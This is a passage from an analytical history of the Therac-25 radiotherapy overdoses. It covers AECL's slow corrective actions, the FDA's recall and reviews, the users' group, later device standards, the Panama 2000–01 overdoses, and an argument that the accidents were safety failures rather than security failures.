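November is the more likely date, though Hager and the reviewer may both have relied on Still. If that date is right, AECL knew of the suit before it answered questions from Yakima and Tyler. FDA investigators commented that the company had no way to follow up reports of suspected accidents, and Leveson and Turner found no sign that it investigated this accident when the suit arrived.

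The hospital's staff and AECL both refused to believe that the machine had burned the patient, and nobody acknowledged it until long afterwards. The other clinics with Therac-25s knew nothing about her, and most of what they eventually learned came from talking to one another.

### What the Canadians asked for

AECL learned of the Hamilton overdose within days, when the clinic reported the injury, and sent an engineer. The FDA and the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau also learned that there was a problem. On 1 August 1985, six days after the accident, AECL wrote to four users in the United States, telling them to check by eye that the ion chamber was in place before every treatment and to stop if the machine showed "H-tilt" with an incorrect dose. The letter did not mention that a patient had been hurt, and users later said that nobody had ever told them.

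The FDA classed AECL's modifications as a Class II recall, a category for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. That classification is hard to reconcile with an injury that would have required a hip replacement.

Gordon Symonds, who headed the Canadian bureau's work on advanced X-ray systems, analysed the machine and found fault with both its hardware and its software. He listed four changes the machine needed to meet the minimum requirements of Canada's 1971 Radiation Emitting Devices Act. One was to redesign the microswitches. Another was to make a dose-rate fault end the treatment with a "suspend", which would have stopped the operator from restarting with the "P" key. On 8 November 1985 the bureau's director, Ernest Létourneau, asked AECL to make the changes.

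An independent consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic concluded in September that something other than the computer should verify the turntable's position. He suggested a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose output changes continuously as a shaft turns. In November the bureau asked AECL for an independent interlock of this kind. The clinic's lawyer made the same request in January 1986, citing continuing trouble with the turntable, including four incidents at Hamilton.

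AECL changed the microswitches, which it believed had caused the Hamilton accident. It cut the maximum number of one-key restarts from five to three rather than ending them, and it did not install the potentiometer. If the beam fired on every attempt at Hamilton, the new limit would still have allowed three firings, totaling roughly 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

If AECL had made all the changes Canadian regulators wanted by the end of 1985, some later patients would have benefited and others would not. Suspending treatment automatically after a dose-rate fault would probably have spared Ray Cox his second overdose at Tyler, provided that AECL counted Malfunction 54 as such a fault. An independent turntable interlock would very likely have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. It would not have prevented the first overdose of either Tyler patient, because the turntable was in the right position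 for the corrected prescription and the beam settings were wrong.

Symonds may be right that the bureau would have compelled AECL to comply if the Tyler accidents had not changed everyone's priorities. But five months after Létourneau's letter, AECL had still not met the demands and hospitals were still treating patients with the machines.

### What AECL told Yakima and Tyler

In February 1986, AECL's technical support supervisor told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused the striped burn and that there had apparently been no other such burns. The supervisor added that the matter had gone to the company's Hazards Committee, "as is normal practice". It is not known what the committee did with the report.

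Four weeks after that letter, the Tyler machine overdosed Cox. Two AECL engineers came to test it, and the one from the head office in Canada reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager says he asked whether AECL knew of any other overexposures, and that its staff, including the quality assurance manager, said they knew of none.

Leveson and Turner call this answer odd, which understates the problem. AECL had already investigated the Hamilton accident, modified the machines in response and reported to the FDA. It had also received the Yakima hospital's letter, and by its own account it learned of the Marietta lawsuit at about this time.

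The support supervisor who wrote the Yakima letter might not have known about Hamilton or Marietta, since the company did not track complaints. That explanation is much less plausible for the quality assurance manager at Tyler, who later testified about the company's tests after Hamilton. However, the only evidence for the Tyler conversation is Hager's recollection, and no document shows that anyone at AECL decided to conceal the accidents.

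Whatever AECL's motive, the hospitals acted on its answers. Yakima's staff stopped looking for a machine fault. Tyler put its machine back into service, and four days later the machine gave Verdon Kidd a fatal dose. Neither hospital could examine the software, so their best available clue was that other patients had been burned, and only AECL could tell them that.

### Rules for makers, none for hospitals

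The FDA had not tested the Therac-25 before hospitals bought it. The maker of a medical accelerator could use pre-market notification, which required it to show that its product was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The FDA demanded full approval only if the maker failed to show this. In 1984, 94 per cent of medical devices entered the market through pre-market notification.

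The procedure suited the Therac-25 badly. The machine resembled the Therac-20, another dual-mode accelerator with a PDP-11, and some of its software was already in use. The important difference was that AECL had left out the Therac-20's hardware interlocks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the procedure in testimony in November 1989, saying that the FDA cleared most devices as equivalent to products from before 1976 without direct evidence that they were safe or effective.

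A full approval review might not have caught the problem either. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (1989) counted 28 recalls between 1983 and 1988 of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review but had design faults. One was a heart valve whose struts could break, which killed patients. An FDA reviewer relying on AECL's 1983 fault tree would have seen reassuringly low failure probabilities.

Once a device was on sale, the FDA depended on others to tell it about accidents. From 13 December 1984, manufacturers and importers had to report to the FDA any information they learned of that reasonably suggested a device might have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and any malfunction that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals did not have to report any of this to the FDA or the manufacturer.

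The rule was less than six months old when Yarbrough was injured. One could argue that Still's phone call was only a technical question and did not trigger the rule, but it is much harder to argue that a lawsuit claiming that the machine had burned a patient did not. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not hear about Marietta until after the Tyler accidents. It learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department and was well into its investigation when AECL filed its own report.

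AECL was not unusual in failing to report problems to the FDA. The GAO estimated in 1989 testimony that in any year since 1985, only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so. A study of ten hospitals found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of their device problems, because most reports were made orally to manufacturers or intermediaries.

Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals, nursing homes and distributors in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. Under that law, Kennestone would have had to report Yarbrough's injury once its staff suspected the machine. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, a later review, concluded that the FDA did not systematically make sure that reported problems were resolved. Hospitals and manufacturers told GAO that they did not know how the FDA used their reports.

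More recent criticism concerns recalls. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank strongly critical of the industry, cites a GAO finding that the FDA was late in terminating device recalls 73.9 per cent of the time between 2020 and 2024. Terminating a recall closes the case, so delay at that stage does not mean that patients went without a warning, but it does suggest that the agency still struggles to see repairs through.

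### Thirteen months of revisions

AECL sent its accident report to the FDA on 15 April 1986, the day it told clinics to disable the up-arrow key. The FDA found the letter to the clinics inadequate because AECL had not explained the defect, the danger or the reason for disabling the key, and had conveyed no urgency. An operator could reasonably have concluded that the key was only a nuisance. On 2 May the FDA used its powers under the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act to declare the machine defective. It told AECL to notify its customers again and to submit a corrective action plan for its approval.

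| AECL's submission | Contents | The FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1986, first plan | Six items | 23 July: agreed with the direction; asked for software details and a test plan |
| 26 September 1986 | Documents on the software, no test plan | 30 October: found the accident description and flow diagrams too vague |
| 12 November 1986, Revision 1 | Twelve new software items and a test plan | 11 December: wanted more suspensions, clearer messages and testing after every change |
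| 22 December 1986, Revision 2 | Dose faults suspend treatment; clearer messages; wider tests | 10 February 1987, after Yakima: insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable |
| 5 March 1987, Revision 3 | Repairs for Tyler and Yakima together | 9 April: found errors in a circuit description; questioned the potentiometer's reliability |
| 1 May 1987, Revision 4 | Changes requested by the FDA and users | 26 May: approved, subject to final tests and a safety analysis |
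| 21 July 1987, Revision 5 | Final plan | Had already approved it verbally by 6 July |

AECL's first plan improved on its letter to the clinics. Besides repairing the Tyler error, AECL proposed to turn all 64 numbered malfunctions into full suspensions and to stop the beam after one pulse that was too strong instead of after three. The software and a new circuit board independent of the program would each be able to stop the beam this way. One FDA reviewer still asked whether the company had considered every possible hardware protection.

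In July the FDA asked AECL for a documented test plan. AECL replied in September that it had no single plan or report because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". In October an FDA reviewer complained that AECL had ignored the request and wrote that the company needed "changes in software QA [quality assurance] attitudes". The reviewer also wondered whether the Marietta lawsuit should have alerted AECL to the software problem before the Tyler accidents.

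In November 1986 AECL still wanted to keep the one-key restart for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults. The console had shown a beam-tilt fault at Hamilton. The FDA refused, saying that these faults came from the system that measured the dose and should therefore act as safety interlocks. AECL gave way in December, thirteen months after the Canadian bureau had asked for dose-rate faults to suspend treatment.

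The FDA also insisted that AECL check that each machine received an exact copy of the new software, and that it repeat its tests when it changed the software again. AECL had not planned to do either. Retesting mattered because the program's routines shared variables, so a repair to one could easily have caused errors in another.

### The users organise

The physicists who ran the Therac-25s began to compare notes in the summer of 1986. They formed a user group, which first met at the annual conference of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. All the users present complained about how little AECL had told them. Its representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet".

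Still wrote to the group's first newsletter that autumn, listing eight major problems with the machine. Some were cosmetic, such as leftover text on the screen. Another was that the program used "phantom tables" of stand-in values to trigger the interlocks when data failed to load from tape. The usual method would have been a checksum, a number calculated from the data to reveal errors. He asked whether the machine's safety relied too much on software interlocks. The second Yakima patient received his overdose a few months later.

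The group's second meeting, in March 1987, brought together AECL, the clinics with their technical and legal staff, the FDA, and several Canadian authorities. They reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a prioritized list of modifications. Symonds thought the meeting very important because everyone reached a consensus in one day.

The consensus did not include outside scrutiny of the software. The users wanted an independent evaluation of it, access to the source code and a printed record to help diagnose faults. AECL's quality assurance manager said that an independent evaluation "might not be possible". He said that two outsiders had already examined the program, but he could not name them. He also said that the machine had too little memory for a record of faults and that AECL would not release the code. According to him, AECL had tested its planned changes but had not documented the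 tests.

Leveson and Turner conclude that the users were mainly responsible for getting the machine fixed, and the record largely supports them. Hager reproduced the Tyler error, a physicist in Chicago found the same error in the Therac-20, and clinics in Vancouver and Halifax added their own safeguards. But the users could not force AECL to submit anything. Without the FDA's power to reject AECL's plan, they would probably have got much less of what they asked for.

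### Why the FDA wanted hardware

Until January 1987, the FDA mainly assessed whether AECL had fixed the Tyler error, and it let clinics keep using the machines with the up-arrow key disabled. The second Yakima accident, which did not involve editing treatment data, showed that disabling the key protected patients from only one error.

AECL phoned its users on 26 January with instructions for avoiding the new problem. Since the accident, it had also told them to check the turntable's position by eye. It had given the same instruction after the Hamilton accident but later told them they could stop.

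On 10 February the FDA told AECL that the plan was insufficient. It asked for corrections to the newly discovered software faults and for a hardware interlock that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. AECL had announced such a circuit to its customers a week earlier, after talking to the FDA and the users.

The director of the FDA's Division of Radiological Products gave the reasoning in a memo on 18 February, in which he doubted that the software was free of other serious errors. He wrote that his staff could not possibly find every way it might fail. They could reasonably expect the plan to correct the deficiencies behind the Tyler accidents, but they had no such assurance about the machine as a whole. A hardware interlock would keep the beam off while the turntable was in the wrong place, whatever the software commanded, so it could protect patients without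 anyone having to predict the next error.

In June 1987, near the end of the process, an FDA reviewer found that the data AECL had submitted to prove that the Tyler repair worked showed "the exact opposite result". According to the table, editing a prescription had no effect on the beam. AECL's quality assurance manager could not explain this at first. He later called back to say that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, that he and others had seen the machine work properly, and that AECL would repeat the test. His explanation was probably true, but the error can't have helped AECL, which relied mainly on its testing to defend its software.

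### The stop on routine use

The FDA's notice of 10 February also asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. Canada's Health Protection Branch gave the company the same instruction for Canadian users. AECL wrote to its customers on 20 February, and the recommendation stood until August. Clinics could still use the machine, with extreme caution, on patients whose need outweighed the risk.

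The wording reflected the FDA's inability to order a recall without going to court. According to GAO, companies had initiated all the recalls it studied, at least formally. When the FDA approved the plan in May, it raised the action to a Class I recall, the most serious category, for products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. GAO found 48 Class I recalls among 1,635 recalls over six years. The entry for the Therac-25, dated 3 June 1987, covers the five American machines.

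The same entry lists "No" for whether the FDA held a device report on the problem, but the entry is probably wrong. Leveson and Turner, who worked from the FDA's own documents, describe a report from AECL after Tyler, and GAO warned of contradictions and missing data in the database it used.

Leveson and Turner call the FDA's response impressive for an agency with so little experience of software. Its scrutiny of the manufacturer's plan to correct the machines deserves the praise, but its decision to leave them running from May 1986 is harder to defend, because it had already declared them defective and a man at Yakima received a fatal overdose eight months later.

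The FDA had reasons to wait before asking AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25. Shutting down a cancer clinic's machine also harms patients, and disabling one key seemed to remove the only known cause. But the agency had AECL's files on the Hamilton accident, which no editing error was known to explain. AECL complied within ten days of the request, so the FDA's lack of power to order a stop was probably not the reason it had waited.

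### What AECL finally changed

The final plan largely gave the Canadians what they had asked for in 1985.

| Request after Hamilton | AECL's response at the time | Final plan, July 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable position switches | New switch logic, September 1985 | Further improvements to the position logic |
| Suspend treatment after dose-rate faults | Fewer one-key restarts | Suspend after any interruption by the dose-measuring system |
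| A turntable check independent of the computer | None | Potentiometer, with a visible reading for the operator, and an interlock against firing in the wrong position |

AECL also added an interlock on the bending magnet that checked for the target and flattening filter whenever the machine was set for X-rays. This was probably the most important change for the Tyler sequence, because a turntable reading alone would have looked correct. Operators also got readable messages in place of the malfunction numbers, and a foot switch that they had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved. The plan also included 23 other software changes.

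The single-pulse shutdown was a backup safeguard. How much it reduced the dose depends on how many pulses the machine fired in the 0.3 seconds it previously took to stop, which varied from clinic to clinic. If the 25,000 rads that AECL measured came from 30 equal pulses, one pulse would have delivered about 830 rads, roughly four times a usual treatment. If there were 100 pulses, one would have delivered 250 rads. Either dose would have been an overdose, but probably not a fatal one if delivered to a small area of skin and muscle.

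AECL postponed a requested push-button switch for selecting the mode and energy, and offered an additional fixed ion chamber as an option. It treated software documentation as a low priority and did not expect to have any ready for the FDA for more than a year. The safety analysis the FDA had required then led to further hardware interlocks, which AECL planned to finish installing by the middle of 1989, more than three years after the Tyler accidents.

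Ed Miller of the FDA wrote in 1987 that nobody could be absolutely certain they had found every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. No further catastrophe involving the Therac-25 has been reported.

### Panama, 2000–01

The next well-known series of radiotherapy overdoses involving software happened at the National Oncology Institute in Panama City. Between August 2000 and March 2001, the institute overdosed 28 patients on a cobalt-60 machine, which treats tumours with gamma rays from a radioactive source. Saltzer (1996), in MIT teaching notes that he updated in 2002, gives the number of deaths as five and presents the case as a recent parallel to the Therac-25. He names MultiData Systems as the maker of the machine, but the company supplied the treatment-planning software, which calculated how long each exposure should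 last.

The hospital's staff placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue, but the program accepted at most four. When doctors wanted a fifth, the staff found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. The program accepted some of these entries without a warning and calculated treatment times up to about twice the correct length. The staff did not check the times by hand, and the cobalt machine ran for exactly the calculated times.

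None of the hardware that AECL added in 1987 would have prevented this, because the machine followed the prescription. The software ran on a separate computer that did not control the beam. As at Tyler, experienced staff had found a quicker or more convenient way to enter data that the designers had not foreseen, and nothing on the screen suggested that the result was wrong. A short hand calculation would have exposed the error here, but not at Tyler, where the prescription on the screen was correct.

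### The standards in force now

In the 1980s AECL could decide for itself how to develop its software. Device makers now work to international standards, including ISO 14971 on risk management, whose current edition dates from 2019. Under this standard, a maker must identify its product's hazards, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the product is on sale. It must try safer design first, then protective measures built into the device, and only then warnings and training. A letter asking clinics to check the turntable by eye falls into the last category.

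IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It requires manufacturers to sort their software into three classes according to the harm it could cause, and the strictest class requires the most design documentation and testing. When classifying software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail and may count only protections outside it. Under these rules, the Therac-20's scanning circuits would count as protection, but the Therac-25's software checks would not.

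IEC 62304 also requires the manufacturer to record each reported problem, investigate it, inform those affected where appropriate and look for trends across reports. Under the standard, the manufacturer would have recorded Still's phone call, the Hamilton injury and the letter from Yakima in one file.

The FDA accepts evidence that a maker has followed these two standards but does not require them. Its compulsory quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality management standard, since 2 February 2026. ISO 13485 requires makers to manage risk throughout a product's development and to have procedures for handling complaints.

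Such standards mostly regulate how a company works, and a company can follow them and still misjudge a hazard. They work best against the kind of failures AECL could have seen in its own records, and the Panama accident is a harder case. ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would seem to include a hospital using five blocks with a program that accepts four, but someone at the company still has to imagine what the staff will type.

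## Why these were safety failures and not security failures

Engineers treat the Therac-25 accidents as safety failures and not security failures mainly because nobody in the published record tried to hurt a patient. The injuries would have been the same if someone had, but a fault that does harm only by chance calls for different protection from one that somebody is trying to exploit.

### The usual test

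A security problem is usually described as having three parts: an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the safety of an AI system as its ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. It defines security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that these stay confidential, intact and available.

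The Therac-25 contained no AI, but Lin and colleagues take their distinction between safety and security from older engineering usage. In one of their examples, a system that misreads an X-ray because of flaws in the image has a safety problem, while one that misreads it because an attacker tampered with its training data has a security problem.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a more detailed scheme. It defines a fault as the cause of an error in a system, and sorts the faults that people cause by objective. A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to do harm, either while building the system (a hidden "logic bomb", for instance) or while it is in use (a break-in). All other human-made faults are nonmalicious. These include mistakes, where people do something without being aware of it, and bad decisions,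 where they do what they meant to do without realising that it is wrong.

The Therac-25 had both kinds of nonmalicious fault. Turning off the magnet flag too early looks like a mistake. Leaving out the Therac-20's interlocks was a decision, and Avižienis and colleagues say such decisions generally come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost.

They also separate accidents from incompetence, and say that a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to judge which it was when people are injured or killed. No board or court did so for the Therac-25 accidents. We can be fairly confident that AECL's faults were not malicious, but nobody with the necessary evidence has ruled on whether they came from incompetence.

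Definitions of safety differ in how they classify deliberate harm. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, whatever the cause. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) similarly defines safety as freedom from accident or losses, and security as freedom from adversarial failures. Under these definitions, a deliberate overdose would be a failure of both. Under Lin and colleagues' definitions, it would be a security failure first, which could then lead to a safety failure.

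A rival test leaves intent aside. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separating them by the direction of harm. Safety means that the system does not harm its environment, and security means that threats in the environment do not harm the system. The paper describes this as a useful contrast and not a complete definition.

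Both tests classify the Therac-25 accidents as safety failures, because the machine harmed the patients and nobody was attacking it. The tests give different answers when someone with full authority uses a working machine to hurt a patient. The direction test classifies this as a safety failure, because the machine harms its environment without being harmed itself, while the intent test classifies it as a security failure. The intent test seems better here, since the hospital would need to deal with a person and not a fault.

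### Six accidents without an adversary

The Therac-25 accidents had two of the three parts of a security problem, an asset and vulnerabilities, but no adversary. The asset was the treatment and, through it, the patient's health. The vulnerabilities were at least the two known software errors and the lack of interlocks, which let those errors do harm. In every accident for which there is an account of the controls, authorised staff gave ordinary commands to deliver a prescribed treatment.

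The record supports this conclusion better for some accidents than for others.

| Accident | What the staff did | Cause | How well the record rules out an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | Started a prescribed electron treatment; nobody recorded the keystrokes | Unknown | Weakly: no printout and no careful investigation |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | Started a prescribed treatment and pressed "P" after each pause | Unknown; possibly the counter overflow | Fairly well: the symptoms resemble those at Yakima in 1987 |
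| Yakima, December 1985 | No published account | Unknown | Weakly: the hospital blamed the machine only 14 months later |
| Tyler, March and April 1986 | Corrected a typing error and turned on the beam | Editing error | Very well: the operator's own keystrokes reproduced the fault |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Gave the "set" command and turned on the beam | Counter overflow | Well: the software error explains the accident, and a test film resembled the one left under the patient |

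For the three accidents of 1985, the absence of any sign of intrusion is weak evidence against tampering. There is no report that anyone looked for tampering, and the machine kept no log that could have recorded it. The case for accident is indirect. The Therac-25 had faults that could cause such injuries on their own, so sabotage is not needed to explain them.

AECL's behaviour also counts against sabotage. The company was facing lawsuits, which gave it a reason to blame an outsider, but no published document shows it raising the possibility of tampering. It blamed a switch at Hamilton and suggested an electrical fault at Tyler. A saboteur would have needed access to separate machines in Georgia, Ontario and Washington State. Leveson and Turner describe a terminal, a hand control, a service keyboard and a tape from which the machine loaded data, but no connection to other computers.

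The only remaining possible attacker is someone inside AECL. Little is known about the programmer, and Avižienis and colleagues count code that a developer plants to cause harm as a malicious fault. But nothing about the error behind the Tyler accidents or the overflow suggests intent. The Tyler error was also in the Therac-20, where the hardware kept it harmless, and that would be an odd place to plant a malicious fault. The overflow is the kind of mistake that university teachers warned their students about.

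### What a security review would have found

Avižienis and colleagues write that security work had in the past concentrated on confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who have no right to it. Definitions of security always included integrity and availability, but these received less attention. If AECL had asked a computer security specialist to examine the Therac-25 in 1985, the specialist would probably have wanted to know who could use the console, read the patients' data or get hold of the program.

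The Therac-25 did have security weaknesses. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes a group of routines that let the operator examine and change the machine's set-up values and the limits at which its interlocks acted. Until the repairs of 1987, people at a clinic could copy the control program, and an operator could switch the machine into service mode during a treatment. The published descriptions mention no password. The sample screen that Leveson and Turner reproduce has a field for the operator's identification, but it contains "T25V02-R03", which looks more like a software version number than a person's identification.

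AECL's final plan stopped both the copying and the switch into service mode. Its first plan had included a protective circuit that only administrative staff could reset. A security specialist would recommend access controls like these, but they make just as much sense as protection against a hurried operator or a clinic running the wrong version of the program. Nothing in the published account suggests that AECL or the FDA had an intruder in mind.

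None of these measures would have prevented the accidents with known causes.

| Measure | Effect at Tyler and at Yakima in 1987 |
|---|---|
| A password at the console | None; the operators were authorised and would have known it |
| Limits on service mode | None; the operators were giving ordinary treatments |
| Protection of patients' records | None; nobody misused them |
| Secrecy of the program | Already in place; it kept the hospitals from examining the code |
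| A log of who typed what, and when | Too late for the first overdose at each clinic, but it could have shown the fast correction at Tyler in March 1986 |

Only the log might have saved someone. When AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine in March, they did not know that the operator had changed the mode within eight seconds. A timed record of her keystrokes would have shown them what to try, three weeks before Verdon Kidd's treatment. The users asked AECL for a printed record in 1987 to diagnose faults, which is a safety purpose, but someone investigating a break-in would need the same record.

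AECL kept the Therac-25's code secret as its property, and a security specialist worried about attackers might well have approved. Because there was no attacker, the secrecy protected AECL's commercial interests but did nothing for the patients.

A different sort of security review might have found the editing error. The specialist would have had to try to make the machine misbehave at the console by typing quickly, changing entries and entering things out of order. Students in Chicago did this by accident every time a new class started. But such a test would have been an attack on the whole machine, well beyond a review of passwords and secrecy, and it would have worked because the tester was trying to cause trouble.

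### Luck and choice

Accidents and attacks can involve the same fault, but they differ in how often it produces harm. By the rough count used earlier, about one treatment in 8,000 at Tyler set off the editing error. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, could produce it whenever he wanted once he had practised typing fast enough. The software had not changed, but he knew the sequence and entered it deliberately, which made the fault thousands of times more frequent.

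Hager was trying to protect patients, but an adversary would have needed only what he used, which was the console and an evening of practice. He did not see the code or open the machine. The screen would have shown a correct prescription throughout, and the machine would have kept no record of the keystrokes. If someone had done this to a patient on purpose, the hospital would have had the same evidence it had in March 1986: a burned man, an error message nobody understood, and a machine that passed its calibration.

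Knowledge mattered as much as intent in triggering the fault. AECL's engineers tried for a day to reproduce Malfunction 54 and failed because they didn't know about the operator's quick correction. Hager succeeded because the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. An adversary without that information would have had to rely on luck nearly as much as the engineers did.

The overflow behind the 1987 accident at Yakima would have been harder for an attacker to exploit. It occurred only if the "set" command arrived while the counter stood at zero, and the console did not show the counter. A press at a random moment had about a 1 in 256 chance of triggering it, so an attacker would have needed 256 attempts on average. At half a minute each, that is about two hours, which is impractical with a patient on the table.

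A better-informed adversary could have timed his press with a stopwatch if the counter started from zero when data entry closed. If it then rose by one every tenth of a second, it would have returned to zero after about 25.6 seconds. With presses typically off by about a tenth of a second, he would have hit the right tenth of a second more than a third of the time, about a hundred times better than chance. But the published account does not say where the counter started, and the stopwatch would have been useless if the counter carried over a value from the previous patient.

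Someone who could alter the program could have turned off the turntable check for every treatment, without having to time anything. AECL corrected the error by storing a fixed nonzero value in the counter on every pass, and storing zero instead would have disabled the check. The 1-in-256 figure therefore describes the risk from operators who know nothing of the counter, while an adversary's odds depend on what they know and which parts of the machine they can reach.

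Lin and colleagues write that in safety the "adversary" is often complexity, uncertainty or an incomplete understanding of how a system behaves. The metaphor is fair, but it hides the difference that matters most here, which is that a human attacker can improve with practice. The editing error did not become more likely to hurt the next patient after Kidd just because it had already hurt two, whereas a person who had exploited it twice would probably have found the third time easier.

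### What intent does to the arithmetic

Multiplying probabilities at a fault tree's AND gates is safe only if the causes are independent, and an adversary can bring about several of them at once. In NASA's example of three rubber seals, cold has the same effect by making all the seals fail together, but an adversary can also look for the combination that does the most damage.

The illustrative figures used earlier for a programming error and an independent microswitch show how much this matters.

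| | Ordinary use | Someone at the console who can trigger the error at will | Someone who can also disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming error occurs | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Switch fails to stop the beam | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Overdose | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

The switch in the middle column was there to guard against accidents, but it also stops the person at the console 99,999 times out of 100,000, because nothing he types affects it. The last column shows that a hardware interlock resists an adversary only while he can't get at it, and the interlock's failure rate doesn't measure how hard that is.

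This is why past use is such weak evidence that a system will withstand an attack. From 2,700 hours of use, AECL could estimate, though poorly, how often ordinary operators would run into a dangerous error, but not what would happen if an operator deliberately looked for one.

The FDA's advice on the cybersecurity of medical devices reflects this difference. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency's 2023 guidance tells manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risk by exploitability, roughly how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness, rather than by likelihood or probability. The FDA has revised the guidance twice since then, most recently in February 2026 (Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

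The Therac-25's editing error and overflow error are hard to rank by the number of people they hurt. The editing error caused two accidents, and the overflow caused one and possibly as many as three. But the editing error was far more exploitable, because anyone at the keyboard could learn to trigger it. The risk of accidents was a good reason to repair both at once. If the manufacturer had been worried about attacks and had time to repair only one, it should have started with the editing error.

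Probability has some place in security. Insurers price burglary cover using records of how often burglars strike. But those records cover many burglars and houses over many years, and nobody had comparable records of attacks on radiotherapy machines in the 1980s. The rate of attack can also jump as soon as a weakness becomes public, whereas publicity about a defect helps prevent accidents. The FDA objected to AECL's letter of April 1986 because it did not explain the defect. A full explanation would clearly have helped hospitals avoid accidents, but it would also have shown anyone who wanted to misuse the machine how to do so.

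Some methods don't use probabilities. The model of the Therac-25 that Shih and colleagues analysed doesn't include how often an operator departs from the prescribed steps. A program checks whether the machine stays safe when a given extra step is allowed. They describe the unsafe step as mistakenly selecting electron therapy, but the model doesn't represent whether a step is a mistake, so the result would be the same if the operator did it on purpose.

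Intent matters again in choosing which steps to check. Shih and colleagues checked only those that could plausibly happen. If "plausibly" means what a nurse might do on a busy day, that selection suits a safety analysis but could be badly wrong for a security analysis, because an adversary would be most interested in the steps nobody expects.

### Checksums, keyed codes and phantom tables

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with two ways of checking a message, and the Therac-25 lacked the simpler one.

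A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a block of data and stores beside it. Any computer that later reads the data repeats the calculation and compares the results. The simplest version adds up the values and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. If a table contains 25, 200, 14 and 13, the total is 252, so the checksum is also 252. If a fault on the tape turns the 200 into 72, the total drops to 124, which doesn't match the checksum, and the computer rejects the table.

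The checksum works well against accidents. If the whole table turned into random garbage, the checksum would still match by chance about once in 256 times. Longer checksums match by chance much less often, and the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) that Lin and colleagues use as their example is also better at catching the kinds of damage that noise tends to cause. But none of them works against a forger, because the formula is not secret. A person who changes the 200 to 72 can also change the stored checksum from 252 to 124, and the table will pass every time.

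Stopping the forger requires a message authentication code, which the computer calculates from the data and a secret key. Someone without the key can still alter the table but cannot work out the matching code. A guess at a 128-bit code has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. The protection works only if the key stays secret. On a machine like the Therac-25, the program would have had to hold the key, and until 1987 people at the clinics could copy the program.

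The Therac-25 did not even have a checksum on the data it loaded from tape. It relied on "phantom tables", which Tim Still, the Marietta physicist, had complained about to the other users. The published account does not explain the mechanism in detail, but the tables were presumably filled with stand-in values that the interlocks would reject. Real data would replace these values when it arrived, and if none arrived, the machine would not run.

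That would catch a tape that failed to load, but not one that loaded with a wrong number, because the wrong number would replace the stand-in just as a correct one would. A checksum would catch both. It is also stored apart from the treatment values, so the program can't read it as one.

Confusion of this kind apparently led the program to silently replace very low doses with a phantom figure, so a mechanism meant to stop the machine when data were missing supplied data instead. The published account does not give the dose a patient would have received. In its February 1987 notice, the FDA named this as a feature that could expose patients unnecessarily, and it required AECL to correct it.

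AECL knew how to write a checksum, since its program included a low-priority "check sum processor" that ran periodically. Leveson and Turner do not say what it checked. In July 1987 the company told users that checksums on the loaded data would have to wait until it had finished the corrective action plan. Nobody asked for a keyed code, and none was needed because nobody was trying to forge the data.

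Neither a checksum nor a keyed code would have prevented the overdoses at Tyler because, as far as anyone knows, the tables of beam settings there were intact and would have passed both checks. The program read the right values for X-rays and used them for a patient whose prescription had since changed to electrons.

### Was it a loss of integrity?

The Tyler accidents can also be made to sound like security failures. The screen showed one treatment while the machine had settings for another. A security specialist would recognise this as a loss of integrity, one of the three properties that security traditionally protects. According to 24x7 Magazine, a trade publication for people who maintain medical equipment, the first of the five security objectives for devices in the FDA's 2026 guidance is authenticity, "including integrity".

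A loss of integrity is not always a security failure. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system. They list it under both security and dependability, their general term for whether users can justifiably trust a system. In the context of security, they add, "improper" means "unauthorized". At Tyler, the operator was authorised to change the mode, and the program that ignored her change was the one AECL had installed. The machine lost integrity in the general sense, because its settings no longer agreed with one another, but nobody had made an unauthorised alteration.

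A machine can also become unavailable without an attacker. Students put the Therac-20 in Chicago out of use when they caused it to blow its fuses, but they were not attacking it.

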